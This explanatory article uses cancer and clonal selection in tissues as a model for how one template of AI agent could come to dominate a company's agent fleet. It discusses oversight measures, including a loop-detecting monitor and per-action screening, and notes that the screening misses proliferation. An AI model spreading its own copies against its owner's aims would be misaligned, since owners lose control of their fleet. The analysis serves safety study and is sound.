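# Cancer as a model of runaway selection among one owner's AI agents

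## What does it mean to compare an owner's AI agents with the cells of a body?

Cancer is a disease in which one line of body cells multiplies faster than its neighbours, spreads, and can kill the body if nothing stops it. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps, with tools such as a browser or a code editor. Companies now run thousands of these agents, and some agents start others. A few researchers have begun to ask whether such a population could develop something like cancer, with one kind of agent crowding out the rest and harming the company that owns them all, even though every agent follows its instructions.

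Suppose a software company uses one kind of AI agent to write code, another to test it and a third to look things up. Every morning the company's scheduler starts a few thousand of each. A coding agent with a large job starts six more coding agents and gives each one part of the work, and some of those start testing agents. By noon, nobody at the company has personally decided how many of each kind are running.

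Real companies run AI agents on a similar scale to this invented one. About 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August 2026 on the main internal platform of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, according to Soni's Reuters report *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. At the security firm Abnormal AI, teams build each agent by choosing tools and guidance from a shared catalogue and adding a system prompt (the standing instructions a model reads before any task). The firm's *How we average 77,800 agent investigations a day on one shared harness* reports that its email classifiers averaged 77,800 investigations a day in the month to 28 October 2026. OpenAI announced in September that 10,000 agents had together solved a famous maths problem in a few days, according to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling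 law"*, which adds that the newer agents work out their own division of labour.

### Agents and cells

Each of the three files in the invented company is a template, which consists of the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its instructions, its tools and any saved memory. A copy is a running instance of a template. A subagent is a copy that another agent starts to do part of a task, and an orchestrator is an agent that divides a task and decides which subagents to start and how many. The company is the principal, or owner, meaning the person or organisation whose aims all these agents exist to serve.

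*Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, uses "principal" more broadly, to cover Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and the users who talk to it. When one Claude directs others, it acts as operator or user for each of them, and it treats whatever they send back as information, not as instructions. This usage works well for deciding whose instructions count. For the comparison with a body, it's better to keep the word for the owner at the top of the chain, because two hundred subagents can serve their orchestrator perfectly well and still waste the owner's money.

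A copy is obedient if it carries out its instructions as the principal intends them. This is stricter than literal compliance. Anthropic wants requests "interpreted neither too literally nor too liberally", and says it does not ask for blind obedience. But obedience describes how one copy does its task, not how often people or other agents start more copies of the same template, and most of the argument about cancer depends on this distinction.

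In this comparison, an organism is a body, such as a human's, whose cells descend from a single fertilised egg and depend on one another to stay alive. A cell lineage is a chain of cells connected by descent. A clone is all the cells that descend from one particular cell and share its mutations (changes in its DNA). The idea of descent applies easily enough to AI agents, since a coding agent, the coders it starts and the coders those start in turn also form a lineage.

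*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) matches features of AI agents to features of cells. The model's weights, which all the agents share, correspond to the genome. The system prompt and any retrieved documents correspond to the epigenome, the chemical marks that help determine which genes a cell uses. The agent's role corresponds to the cell type, and starting an agent corresponds to cell division. Banu also notes that the match is imperfect, because starting an agent uses few resources, is reversible, takes milliseconds rather than the hours or days that development takes, and doesn't happen in physical space.

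Another difference matters more for selection. A dividing cell passes on the changes it has accumulated, including mutations, to its daughters. A new copy of an agent normally starts from the file, so it doesn't inherit what happened to its parent unless something saved it. The organism has no exact counterpart either, because a body can't outlive its cells, whereas an owner can switch off every agent and start again. In the comparison, the owner's aims of having the work done properly and at an acceptable cost take the place of the body's survival.

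### What selection needs

In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) reduced natural selection to three conditions. Individuals in a population differ (variation). Different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates (for agents, some kinds are copied more than others). Offspring resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations (inheritance). While all three hold, the population will change, whatever its members are made of. Lewontin applied these conditions to molecules, cells, whole populations and species, and he counted tumours as a case of natural selection among cells.

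He also pointed out that the conditions don't specify a mechanism of inheritance or a reason for the unequal rates. They don't require scarcity either. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use and one divides faster, the faster strain still becomes a larger share of the mix.

Selection also doesn't require intent, though talk of agents "spreading" can easily suggest that they want to spread. It acts even on molecules, which have no intentions. Lewontin described experiments in which Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, with an enzyme that copies it. Occasional copying mistakes produced variants. When the mixture also contained a compound that slowed copying, the original strand took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0 minutes. Without the compound, both doubled every minute. If those rates held for an hour, the compound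 would raise the ratio of mutant to original about 40,000-fold.

The same arithmetic applies to the software company. Suppose it keeps two versions of its coder on file, an old one and a new one. The fitness of a template is the expected number of successors it leaves in the next round, say the next day. If the new coder's fitness is *m* times the old one's, the ratio of new to old grows by a factor of *m* every day. Writing *p* for the new coder's share of all coder copies,

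$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = m^t \cdot \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

If the new coder starts at 1% of copies with a 10% advantage (*m* = 1.1), it makes up more than half of the copies on day 49, even though no copy has done anything except write code.

Multiplication alone isn't enough for selection, though. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out that a model that replicates by copying its own weight file makes a perfect copy, so it does not evolve. Selection among the company's agents requires at least two templates that differ in a way that affects how often new copies start, and copying must preserve that difference.

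Selection can also be intentional, as it is in breeding, and people do much of the selecting in AI this way. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) has a table of equivalents that matches differences in reproductive success to the choice among candidate models or agents based on evaluations. An owner who tests two coding agents and keeps the better one meets the condition of unequal copying.

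Philosophers of biology still argue over the exact wording of the conditions for evolution by natural selection. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, called Lewontin's summary perhaps the most commonly cited and offered two new formulations for different roles. The textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* recommends reading Lewontin's version as a conditional: if a population has these features, it will evolve. That reading suits the AI case well because whether any real owner's agents have these features is a separate factual question.

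### Three ways to use the comparison

People who bring up cancer when discussing AI can be making quite different claims, and evidence for one may not support another.

The comparison is used most loosely as a metaphor for harmful growth. *Cancer as a Multi-Agent Alignment Failure*, a forum post, applies ideas about AI to biology. It calls cancer "biological paperclip maximizing", after the thought experiment about an AI that destroys the world to increase some trivial number. Its author, a self-described systems architect and trader, treats tumour cells as "rational sub-agents" that have lost touch with the body's goals. The metaphor is vivid, but the post offers a hypothesis without data and doesn't address which cells leave more descendants or why. It also gives the cell an aim, which Lewontin's conditions don't require.

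Banu uses the comparison specifically for a process that has lost its stop signal. In a healthy cell, checkpoints such as the protein p53 halt division or trigger the cell's death when its DNA is damaged. If such a checkpoint fails, the cell can go on dividing when it should stop. Banu's software counterpart is a system that stays busy without making progress, such as a pair of agents that thank each other forever or a debugging agent that keeps creating new bugs while it fixes the old ones.

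The proposed cure is a monitor that checks how much each new observation *o* changes what the agent believes about the state of things, *S*:

$$\mathcal{E}(o) = D_{KL}\big(P(S \mid o)\,\|\,P(S)\big)$$

*P(S)* is the belief before the observation, *P(S | o)* is the belief after it, and *D*<sub>KL</sub> (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far apart the two are. If the average divergence over the last few steps falls below a threshold and the agent hasn't signalled that it is finished, the monitor shuts the agent down. Nobody can read an agent's beliefs directly, so Banu instead uses a score based on how new each message's meaning is and how surprising its wording is. In his benchmarks, a simple repetition detector caught exact loops better than the monitor did.

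This is a reasonable account of stuck agents, but it has little to do with selection. Two agents in a politeness loop leave no successors, so the mix of agents in the company doesn't change. The monitor would also miss a template that spreads because its copies are productive, since their messages keep adding something new and the score stays high. Banu claims only a qualitative similarity, the loss of a stop signal, and he notes that real cancers require several failures and usually grow more slowly than an exponential curve.

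Here, cancer means selection among lineages, in which some lines of copies leave more successors than others and come to make up the population. The preprint *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) compares cancer in this sense with failures in populations of agents that copy themselves.

### A weak claim and a strong claim

The comparison with selection contains two claims, one much weaker than the other. The weaker claim is that the templates copied most will make up a growing share of the copies. Given Lewontin's conditions, this follows almost by arithmetic. The shift may be good for the owner, who wants the new coder to take over if it is better.

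The strong claim is that the shift continues against the owner's aims. This requires that the spread of the templates gaining ground does the owner more harm than good, and that nothing then stops the shift. Lewontin counted both ordinary tissue repair and tumours as selection among cells. After an injury, certain cells reproduce faster than usual, then return to their normal rate when the repair is complete. In a tumour, the feedback that would slow them is gone, and the fast cells crowd out the others. Both cases therefore fit the weak claim, but only the tumour fits the strong one.

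The word "continues" adds its own requirement, because a runaway process needs new heritable differences to keep appearing. Evolution needs variation, but selection generally reduces it, as *Self-Replicating Language Models* also notes. With only two coders on file, the shift ends when the new one has all the work. That might be a serious mistake, but it isn't a runaway process.

The two claims also need different evidence. A weekly record of how many copies each template leaves would largely test the weak claim, provided it came with some check that the relevant differences persist from copy to copy. The strong claim also needs a measure of the owner's aims that doesn't simply go up when more agents run. Raw activity is inadequate, even as a count of demand. In two months, Abnormal AI recorded about 1.04 million attempts to start investigations that its platform had already completed. The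 platform reused the old results, but under a different rule the same emails could have produced many more runs.

Publicly available figures are not yet enough to settle even the weak claim. Anthropic's figure of 30,000 is only a total. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents' actions, and how it divides its computing power. It does not propose tracking what share of the 30,000 comes from each template.

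What an owner needs to do depends on which claim is true. Soni reports that Anthropic screens every action on that platform before an agent carries it out, and that in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or more than 21,000. Such screening can catch a bad action, but it can't catch a problem that lies in how many copies of one template are running when every action is fine. If only the weak claim is true, ordinary bookkeeping will probably be enough, since the owner can look at the bill and change the schedule. If the strong claim is true, an owner could make each AI obedient and still have a fleet that no longer serves them.

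## How does a cell lineage escape the body's control?

Tumours, which fit the strong claim, usually take decades to develop because several separate controls have to fail in the same line of cells. Biologists call this process somatic evolution, a change in the mix of cell lineages within one body through mutation, selection and chance.

In 1975 John Cairns argued that long-lived animals whose tissues constantly renew themselves need protection against natural selection among their own cells. A year later Peter Nowell proposed that most tumours descend from a single cell and become more aggressive as selection favours new variants among its descendants. Huang, Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *The end of the genetic paradigm of cancer*, reject much of this picture but point out that Nowell was more cautious than many of his successors. He noted that some researchers thought parts of the process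 "may represent epigenetic, rather than genetic phenomena", meaning changes that don't alter the DNA sequence.

### From one mutation to a tumour that spreads

The human colon is a good place to follow the steps. Its lining has about 15 million pits called crypts, each with about 2,000 cells. A few stem cells near the bottom of each crypt produce all the others. Those others mature and die, along with any mutations they carry, so only stem cells last long enough to collect several mutations.

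A stem cell miscopies roughly one DNA base in a billion each time it divides. For a gene about 1,000 bases long, the chance of a mutation is therefore about one in a million per division (Calabrese and Shibata, 2010, *A simple algebraic cancer equation*). Most mutations do nothing for the lineage, but a driver mutation gives it an advantage in growth or survival.

A mutation can give a lineage an advantage without making its cells divide faster. Stem cells in a crypt displace one another by chance, and about every eight years the descendants of one of them take over. Certain mutations in a gene called APC seem to make a stem cell less likely to leave its place at the bottom of the crypt. In people who inherit a faulty copy of APC, takeovers happen about every 30 years. Calabrese and Shibata suggest that nearly all colorectal cancers have APC mutations because a lineage that stays in place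 has more time to pick up the next mutation.

As a mutated lineage grows, it becomes more likely to acquire the next mutation it needs. If that mutation has a one-in-a-million chance per division, a single cell would need about a million divisions to acquire it, on average, while a clone of a million cells will produce it about once in a single round of division. The cell that acquires it founds a new clone inside the old one, and the process can repeat. *Cancer and intercellular cooperation* (Bertolaso and Dieli, 2017) describes the usual sequence, in which a benign tumour grows, further mutations turn it into a malignant one, and damage to the cell's DNA repair speeds up the later steps.

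A neoplasm is a mass of cells that has no useful function and usually grows too much and disrupts the tissue around it. Doctors call it a cancer only when it breaks through the thin membrane beneath its tissue or spreads to a distant part of the body (metastasis).

Real tumours don't follow this sequence neatly. Huang and colleagues point out that a new driver mutation rarely takes over a whole tumour, and that tumours contain thousands of genetically distinct clones. Some clones also grow large by luck alone. The last step may not need a mutation at all. Bertolaso and Dieli note that embryos already have a programme that loosens cells from their neighbours and lets them move, and tumour cells can switch it back on. In one study that Calabrese and Shibata cite, about 97% of the mutations in a metastasis were also present in the original tumour. This overlap is weaker evidence than it seems,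 because a metastasis usually forms so late that it has little time to collect mutations of its own.

### What the cells stop doing

A body works only because its cells cooperate. In *Cancer across the tree of life*, Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues (2015) divide this cooperation into five forms and describe cancer as cheating in them. They define cheating as breaking a shared rule in a way that gives the cell a fitness advantage, so a cell that leaves fewer descendants because it broke a rule isn't cheating. They say explicitly that they don't mean an evolved strategy.

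Restrained proliferation comes first on their list. Most adult cells divide rarely or never, and overlapping checks on the cell cycle stop those that start when they shouldn't. Cancer cells get past these checks and keep dividing. In a later paper, *Multicellular cooperation and the hallmarks of cancer*, Maley, Boddy and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "regulated proliferation", since a body also needs its cells to divide at the right moments. They add that single-celled organisms already adjust their division to signals from their neighbours. With multicellular life, cells began to respond in ways that benefit the group, even to their own detriment.

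Cells also die in response to signals. This controlled cell death shapes organs in the embryo, and in the adult it removes cells that are damaged, infected or multiplying too fast. Cancer cells resist these signals, so their lineage grows even if they divide no faster than neighbouring cells.

Division of labour depends on differentiation, the process by which a cell takes on a specialised role. Cancer cells often lose their role or never complete the process, and pathologists grade tumours partly by how much specialisation remains. Aktipis and colleagues found reports of this failure in every form of multicellular life they surveyed. They were surprised that the standard list of cancer's "hallmarks" left it out.

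The fourth form is sharing resources. Cells deep inside a large body can't get enough oxygen by diffusion, so they depend on a transport system such as blood vessels. Tumour cells release signals that make new vessels grow towards them, and they take a large share of what the vessels bring. This happens in other animals too. Biologists have described earthworm muscle tumours that were full of blood vessels.

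Finally, cells maintain their shared environment by building the extracellular matrix, a mesh of proteins that supports tissues, and by clearing away waste and dead cells. Many cancer cells produce enzymes that break the matrix down, which opens a path into neighbouring tissue. Maley and colleagues suggest that fibroblasts, the cells that build much of the matrix, could also gain an advantage if they stopped building it and used the saved resources to divide. They present this as a theoretical possibility and recommend looking for it.

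Their 2025 paper adds staying close together as a sixth form. Healthy cells usually remain beside their neighbours after dividing, held by adhesion molecules and by boundaries such as skin. Cancer cells leave their neighbours during invasion and metastasis, but they may still stay close to one another, and clusters that break away together seem better able to found new tumours. Staying close also means that healthy cells can't simply move away from cheats, so the body needs ways to find and remove cheats where they are.

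The main support for this framework is how widely it applies. Complex multicellular life evolved independently at least seven times by the 2015 count, and Aktipis and colleagues found cancers or cancer-like growths across its branches. But they mostly inferred the cheating from old descriptions of abnormal tissue. For example, seven of 95 brittle stars in one sample had dark lesions. They interpreted the immature cells in the lesions as a failure of division of labour and the lesions' spread as a failure of environmental upkeep. This classification is sensible, but it doesn't test what caused the growths. The categories have also changed. In 2015 they put invasion under environmental upkeep, and ten years later they moved it to the new sixth form.

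Breaking these rules can also hurt the cell that breaks them. Many of the genes involved once helped single-celled ancestors survive hard conditions. When nutrients run short, healthy cells stop dividing and protect themselves, while cancer cells often keep dividing. Maley and colleagues note that fasting before chemotherapy can exploit this difference, because drugs that attack dividing cells then spare more healthy cells.

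### Why one failure is rarely enough

If one mutation in one cell were enough to cause cancer, everyone would have it before adulthood. Calabrese and Shibata give a simple formula for how much protection several controls provide together. Each control is a gate that must fail before a lineage can become a cancer. In the formula, *u* is the chance that a particular gate fails in one division, *d* is the number of divisions, *k* is the number of gates and *N* is the number of stem cells at risk.

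The chance that a gate survives one division is 1 − *u*, so the chance that it survives all *d* divisions is (1 − *u*)<sup>*d*</sup>. The chance that it has failed by then is 1 − (1 − *u*)<sup>*d*</sup>. For all *k* gates to fail in the same lineage, we raise that number to the power *k*. A person stays free of cancer only if this happens in none of the *N* lineages, so the probability of at least one cancer is

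$$P = 1 - \left[1 - \left(1 - (1-u)^d\right)^k\right]^N$$

If *u* = 10<sup>−6</sup>, *d* = 1,000 and *N* = 10<sup>8</sup>, any one gate has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in a given lineage. With three gates, about one lineage in a billion loses them all, so the chance of a cancer among 100 million lineages is about 10%. A fourth gate reduces that chance to about 0.01%. The table gives the results for different numbers of gates and divisions.

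| Gates (*k*) | 1,000 divisions | 10,000 divisions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 3 | about 10% | almost 100% |
| 4 | about 0.01% | about 62% |
| 5 | about 0.00001% | about 1% |

While *P* is small, it is roughly *N*(*ud*)<sup>*k*</sup>. Ten times as many stem cells therefore raise the risk about tenfold, but ten times as many divisions multiply it by about 10<sup>*k*</sup>. With three gates, that is a factor of a thousand, enough to turn a 10% risk into near certainty. Each extra gate greatly reduces the risk as long as divisions stay limited.

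Other models show the same steep drop in probability as the number of required mutations rises. *Mathematical models of tissue stem and transit target cell divisions* puts the probability of colorectal cancer, with no added exposure to mutagens, at about 60% if two mutations are enough, 0.005% if it takes three, and less than a millionth of a per cent if it takes four.

Calabrese and Shibata compared their formula with 108,275 cases of colorectal cancer in American registries. They assumed six gates, each a group of genes with a combined failure rate of 3 × 10<sup>−6</sup>, and 15 million crypts, each with eight stem cells that divide every four days. With these values, the formula gives a risk of slightly under 5% by the age of 100, close to the 5% they take as the real figure. People who inherit a faulty APC gene are born with one gate already gone. Having five gates instead of six makes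 the calculated risk at age 50 about 70 times as high, and these people do get cancer much younger.

We can't determine the number of gates from this fit, because five gates with 40 stem cells per crypt matched the registry data about as well as six gates with eight. The paper says that the formula leaves "considerable freedom" to fit almost any data, and offers it mainly as a teaching tool.

It also makes two important assumptions. The first is that the gates fail independently. If losing one gate makes others more likely to fail, as damage to DNA repair can, then four gates give less protection than the formula implies. The second is that there is no selection among lineages until the last gate has failed, so cells with only the earlier mutations multiply no faster than their neighbours.

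Suppose instead that a cell that has lost two of its four gates grows into a clone of a million cells, and each starts a lineage that divides another 1,000 times. The chance that at least one lineage loses the remaining two gates is about 63%. Without the growing clone, the same 2,000 divisions in each of the 100 million stem cell lineages would give a risk of about 0.16%. Selection before the last failure can therefore undo most of the protection that extra gates provide.

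The formula also errs in the other direction, because it treats every stem cell lineage as surviving for life. Most lineages die out as stem cells replace one another in the crypts, and their mutations disappear with them.

### Does cancer start in a cell or in a tissue?

The explanation so far has started with a mutated cell, which Sonnenschein and Soto (2020), in *Over a century of cancer research*, think is the wrong place to start. In place of this standard account, which they call the somatic mutation theory, they propose their tissue organisation field theory, on which cancer is "development gone awry". *Characterizing causality in cancer* contrasts the two theories' assumptions. The standard theory takes a resting cell as normal and looks for the mutation that makes it divide, whereas Sonnenschein and Soto assume that all cells divide and move unless something restrains them. On their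 view, a tumour grows when the surrounding tissue stops restraining its cells, and the mutations are a by-product.

Their best evidence comes from rats. A mammary gland has an epithelium, the layer of cells that lines its ducts, and a stroma, the supporting tissue around it. The researchers treated epithelial cells in a dish with either NMU, a chemical that causes mutations and cancer, or a harmless liquid. They then transplanted the cells into rats whose own mammary epithelium they had removed. Tumours formed only when the rats' stroma had received NMU, whether or not the transplanted cells had. A mutation in the gene Ha-ras-1, which other researchers had blamed for such tumours, occurred in untreated animals and was missing from several of the cancers.

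Other experiments have turned cancer cells back into apparently normal ones. In the 1970s Beatrice Mintz's group injected cells from a tumour called a teratocarcinoma into early mouse embryos. The embryos grew into mice without cancer, with descendants of the tumour cells in most of their organs. Huang and colleagues also describe liver cancer cells that formed a tumour when researchers injected them into a liver in bulk. When the same number of cells went into the spleen, which scattered them through the liver one by one, they settled among the healthy cells and behaved normally. An object's shape can also matter, since some chemically inert materials cause tumours in animals as solid rods but not as a powder of the same mass.

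Sequencing has revealed further problems with the view that mutations are enough to explain cancer. Some childhood brain tumours have no consistent driver mutations, and healthy tissue can carry clones with well-known cancer mutations for years. Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet, often contains such mutations, yet only about 1% of cases become cancer.

The rat experiment shows that damage to the supporting tissue can start a tumour, at least in this gland and with this chemical, but not that the tumours grew without mutations. The researchers controlled which cells were exposed to NMU, but they couldn't control which mutations appeared later, and Huang and colleagues say that stressed tissue can make a cell's DNA unstable. In a similar experiment with radiation, damaged stroma promoted tumours in cells that had not been irradiated, but those cells already had a mutation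 in TP53, the gene for the checkpoint protein p53.

Vaux's *In defense of the somatic mutation theory of cancer* (2011) responds with examples of cancers whose genetic cause looks much clearer. In chronic myeloid leukaemia, two chromosomes exchange pieces, creating a fused gene that encodes the protein BCR-ABL. In Burkitt's lymphoma, a similar rearrangement switches on the gene c-myc. Vaux finds the strongest support in treatment, because drugs that block the product of a mutant gene work against certain cancers. If BCR-ABL were only a by-product of the disease, it's hard to see why blocking it would help. Some leukaemias later resist imatinib, which blocks BCR-ABL, because their cells have a new mutation in BCR-ABL itself. Huang and colleagues accept that simple Darwinian selection probably explains these cases.

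Vaux's examples are all cancers of blood cells, which don't form ducts or layers as breast and colon cells do, so tissue structure may matter least in these cancers. Inherited cancers don't settle the argument in favor of mutation either, because, as Sonnenschein and Soto point out, every cell in the affected organ carries the inherited mutation, including the stroma.

Experiments on mouse skin suggest that both sides are partly right. A dose of a mutagen produces no tumours until researchers also apply an irritant to the skin repeatedly. DNA sequencing has since shown that the mutations were present all along without visible effect. Huang and colleagues report that tumours also appear if the irritant comes first and the mutagen second. They take this to refute the idea that the mutation must come first, which seems right, but mutation is still one of the causes.

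### When signals between cells fail

Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, proposes that a cell lineage escapes the body's control when the signals between cells break down. All cells, not just nerve cells, keep a voltage across their outer membrane, and many pass ions to their neighbours through channels called gap junctions. Moreddu and Levin (2025), in *Cancermorphic Computing Toward Multilevel Machine Intelligence*, argue that this electrical network helps cells build and maintain organs of the right shape. In their account, a cancer cell disconnects from the network and goes back to behaving like its single-celled ancestors, with the rest of the body as its environment.

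*Beyond Neurons* describes experiments on embryos of the frog *Xenopus* in which researchers used drugs or ion channels to lower the voltage of certain "instructor" cells. Pigment cells elsewhere in the embryo then multiplied wildly and invaded blood vessels and the brain, although they were genetically normal and the researchers had used no carcinogen or cancer gene. Changing instructor cells in the head could affect pigment cells in the tail. *Long-range gap junctional signaling controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis in Xenopus laevis embryos* reports related experiments that did start with a cancer-causing gene. Changing ion channels in cells far from those carrying the gene made tumours significantly less common.

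These results show that cells can behave much like metastatic cancer cells without a mutation, but they don't show that human cancers usually start this way. The pigment cells looked metastatic in a developing tadpole, which is different from a tumour that appears in an adult after decades. In the tumour experiments, the researchers supplied the cancer gene, so voltage affected whether tumours formed but wasn't the only cause. The idea of disconnection may also be too simple, because cells that have lost contact with healthy tissue may still be in close contact with one another. *Cancer: A bioelectric disease?* describes breast cancer cells whose voltages rise and fall together in waves, a pattern that healthy breast cells don't show.

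Moreddu and Levin conclude that robots and computers can't yet suffer anything like cancer, because their parts are passive and have no agendas of their own. That follows only if cancer requires parts with agendas. Selection doesn't require such parts, and the frog experiments don't depend on attributing goals to cells.

### What the disagreement changes

What starts a cancer may differ from what makes it progress. A failure of tissue or of signalling could start the growth, and selection could then favour the lineages that do best under the new conditions. Bertolaso and Dieli suggest something similar, that the state of the tissue may determine whether mutations can give their cells any advantage. Sonnenschein and Soto treat mutations as mere by-products, which is hard to reconcile with the evidence from blood cancers and drug resistance. But the rat and mouse experiments make it just as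 hard to explain every cancer by changes inside a single cell.

Selection among cells can also act on differences other than mutations. A cell's genes regulate one another, and the same genome can settle into many stable patterns of activity, which is why a liver cell and a skin cell can have the same DNA. Huang and colleagues argue that some of these patterns are cancerous, and that mutation or stress can push a cell into one. Some tumour cells survive a drug because of their pattern of gene activity, without a resistance mutation, and their descendants keep that pattern for several generations. After a break in treatment, the tumour may respond to the drug again. These temporary patterns can meet Lewontin's conditions for selection while they last.

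In the tissue account, cells can also share a gate. A healthy stroma protects many cells at once, much as one scheduler controls many agents, so if it fails, all of those cells lose a gate together. The formula leaves this out because it treats every gate as a separate control inside each stem cell, where one cell's failure doesn't affect the others. In the example with 1,000 divisions, suppose that one of the four gates belongs to the tissue and all 100 million stem cells share it. Once it fails, each cell has only three gates left, and the risk rises from about 0.01% to about 10%.

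## Can a cell lineage spread while its cells still do their work?

Some cell lineages spread through healthy tissue while their cells keep working, unlike cancer cells, which stop doing their share of the body's work as they spread. Many of these lineages carry mutations in the same genes that drive cancers. Biologists have studied them closely in the gullet, the developing wing of the fruit fly, the blood and the testis. The effects range from protection against tumours to severe disease in children, depending on the tissue and the gene.

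### Mutant clones in the oesophagus

The oesophagus (the gullet) is lined with layers of cells. Cells at the bottom divide, and their descendants mature, move up and fall away at the surface. *Somatic mutant clones colonize the human esophagus with age* (Martincorena, Fowler and colleagues, 2018) investigated how many of these cells carry mutations. The researchers took lining from nine deceased organ donors aged 20 to 75, none with known oesophageal disease. They cut it into 844 pieces of two square millimetres each and sequenced 74 cancer genes in every piece.

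A mutation may be present in only a few per cent of the cells in a piece, so they read each stretch of DNA hundreds of times. They also modelled the usual sequencing errors at each site to distinguish them from real mutations. The share of reads that carry a mutation roughly indicates how much of the piece the clone covers. The clones they could detect ranged from 0.01 to more than 8 square millimetres.

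A clone can grow large by luck, so the researchers compared mutations that change a protein with silent ones, which alter the DNA but leave the protein the same. If neither kind affects growth, both should turn up as often as chance predicts, and the ratio of their rates after correcting for chance, called dN/dS, should be 1. If some protein-changing mutations help a clone grow large enough to detect, the ratio rises. Writing ω for the ratio, the share of protein-changing mutations that are there because of selection is

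$$\frac{\omega - 1}{\omega}$$

For mutations that cut a protein short, ω was about 8.6, so selection accounts for about 88% of them. For mutations that swap one amino acid for another, ω was about 2.2, so selection accounts for about 55%. Fourteen of the 74 genes showed clear signs of selection.

The most successful mutations were in NOTCH1, the gene for a receptor that influences whether a cell matures. Between 1% and 6% of cells had a NOTCH1 mutation in the three donors under 40, compared with roughly 30% to 80% in five of the six older donors. Yet the researchers saw no lesions in any of the pieces, and neighbouring tissue looked normal under the microscope.

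Tissue can look normal and still work badly, so Abby, Dentro and colleagues examined it in more detail in *Notch1 mutations drive clonal expansion in normal esophageal epithelium* (2023). In human tissue, patches with and without active NOTCH1 had a similar thickness, cell density and level of a cell-division marker. They then deleted the gene throughout the lining of the mouse oesophagus. This changed the activity of 227 genes, but a year later the tissue was as thick as normal and still produced maturing cells at the usual rate.

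The mouse experiments also show how the clones spread. Normally, a division leaves on average one cell that can divide again and one that matures. Mutations in *Notch1* (the mouse version of the gene) raise the average number that can divide again, so the clone grows even though its cells don't divide faster than their neighbours. If that average were 1.02 instead of 1, the clone would double in about 35 rounds of division. Cells that have lost both copies of the gene also cause normal cells at the edge of the clone to mature and leave sooner, which frees space for the clone.

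Once the mutant cells fill the lining, the balance returns almost to normal. According to Fowler and Jones (2022), in *Somatic mutation*, tissue can keep its structure only if the mutants stop expanding. The return to balance isn't always complete. *Cell competition* (Alcolea and Jones, 2015) describes mice in which cells with blocked Notch signalling had replaced the whole lining. After a year or more, the mice were healthy and had no oesophageal tumours, but the bottom layer held 30% more cells than usual and had begun to buckle.

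NOTCH1 mutations occur in only about 10% of squamous cancers of the oesophagus, the type that starts in this lining. They are much more common in normal tissue, so they may hold cancer back. Abby and colleagues tested this by giving mice a mutagen and a drug that together cause tumours. Mice without *Notch1* in the lining developed about as many tumours as the others, but their tumours were smaller. An antibody that blocks NOTCH1 also reduced tumour size in mice with the normal gene.

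Mutant clones can also remove tumours. Colom, Herms and colleagues (2021), in *Mutant clones in normal epithelium outcompete and eliminate emerging tumours*, found that most newly formed tumours in the mouse oesophagus disappeared because clones in the surrounding tissue displaced them. One of the researchers, quoted in Medical Xpress' *Mutated cells drive out early tumours from the oesophagus* (2021), said the clones had "a protective effect", but added that researchers still need to explain why some tumours survive and become cancers.

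Martincorena and colleagues found mutations in TP53, the p53 gene, in 5% to 10% of cells overall and in 20% to 37% of the oldest donor's cells, again in tissue that looked normal. But more than 90% of squamous cancers of the oesophagus have a TP53 mutation, so most of these cancers seem to come from this minority of cells. *Simulations reveal that different responses to cell crowding determine the expansion* describes computer models in which clones with blocked Notch signalling eventually pushed out the p53 clones in every scenario. If this also happens in people, the spread of NOTCH1 mutations is good for people.

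The human evidence for protection is weaker than the mouse evidence. *The Molecular Characterization of Genetic Abnormalities in Esophageal Squamous Cell Carcinoma* describes a score, based partly on the absence of a NOTCH1 mutation, that predicted which abnormal patches in patients would progress. This is consistent with protection, but it's a correlation. Each of the nine donors was also sampled only once, so the evidence that clones grow with age comes from comparing different people.

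### Fruit-fly cells with extra Myc

A fly's wing develops from a small sheet of cells in the larva. In *Drosophila myc regulates organ size by inducing cell competition* (2004), de la Cova, Abril and colleagues raised the level of Myc, a protein that promotes growth, in some of the sheet's cell lineages but not in their neighbours. Normal cells near the altered lineages died because a gene called *hid* triggered their self-destruction.

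Svoysky, Bellah and Johnston (2021), in *Studies of Myc super-competition and clonal growth in Drosophila males and females*, confirmed that healthy cells are outcompeted by cells with more Myc in both sexes. *Transcriptional versus metabolic control of cell fitness during cell competition* describes a case in which the winners had four copies of the Myc gene. They grew into the space left by the healthy cells that died, and the tissue showed no abnormalities in shape.

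*Flamingo participates in multiple models of cell competition* reports how far cells with extra Myc spread in the sheet of cells that becomes the fly's eye. When about half the cells started with extra Myc, their share rose to about 65% by late in the larva's development, so the ratio of Myc-rich to normal cells went from about 1 to about 1.9. The tissue still looked normal, and no tumours formed.

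De la Cova and colleagues found that a fly wing in which some cells had extra Myc reached an appropriate size only if both cell competition and the gene *hid* were working. The wing reached this size partly because the death of other cells offset the growth of the lineage with extra Myc. The researchers suggest that flies may use the same process in normal development to control organ size.

Whether extra Myc does harm depends on the controls around it. Most human cancers produce too much MYC, the human version of the protein. Gallant (2005), reviewing the fly experiments, suggested that Myc may turn cells cancerous partly by subverting this form of size control. The fly experiments cover only the time an organ takes to develop, so they don't test what such clones would do over a long life.

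### Clones in ageing blood

Stem cells in the bone marrow produce blood. In clonal haematopoiesis, one mutated stem cell produces an unusually large share of it. Walsh (2024) says in *The emergence of clonal hematopoiesis as a disease determinant* that these clones grow without obvious changes in the blood and doctors find them mostly in elderly people.

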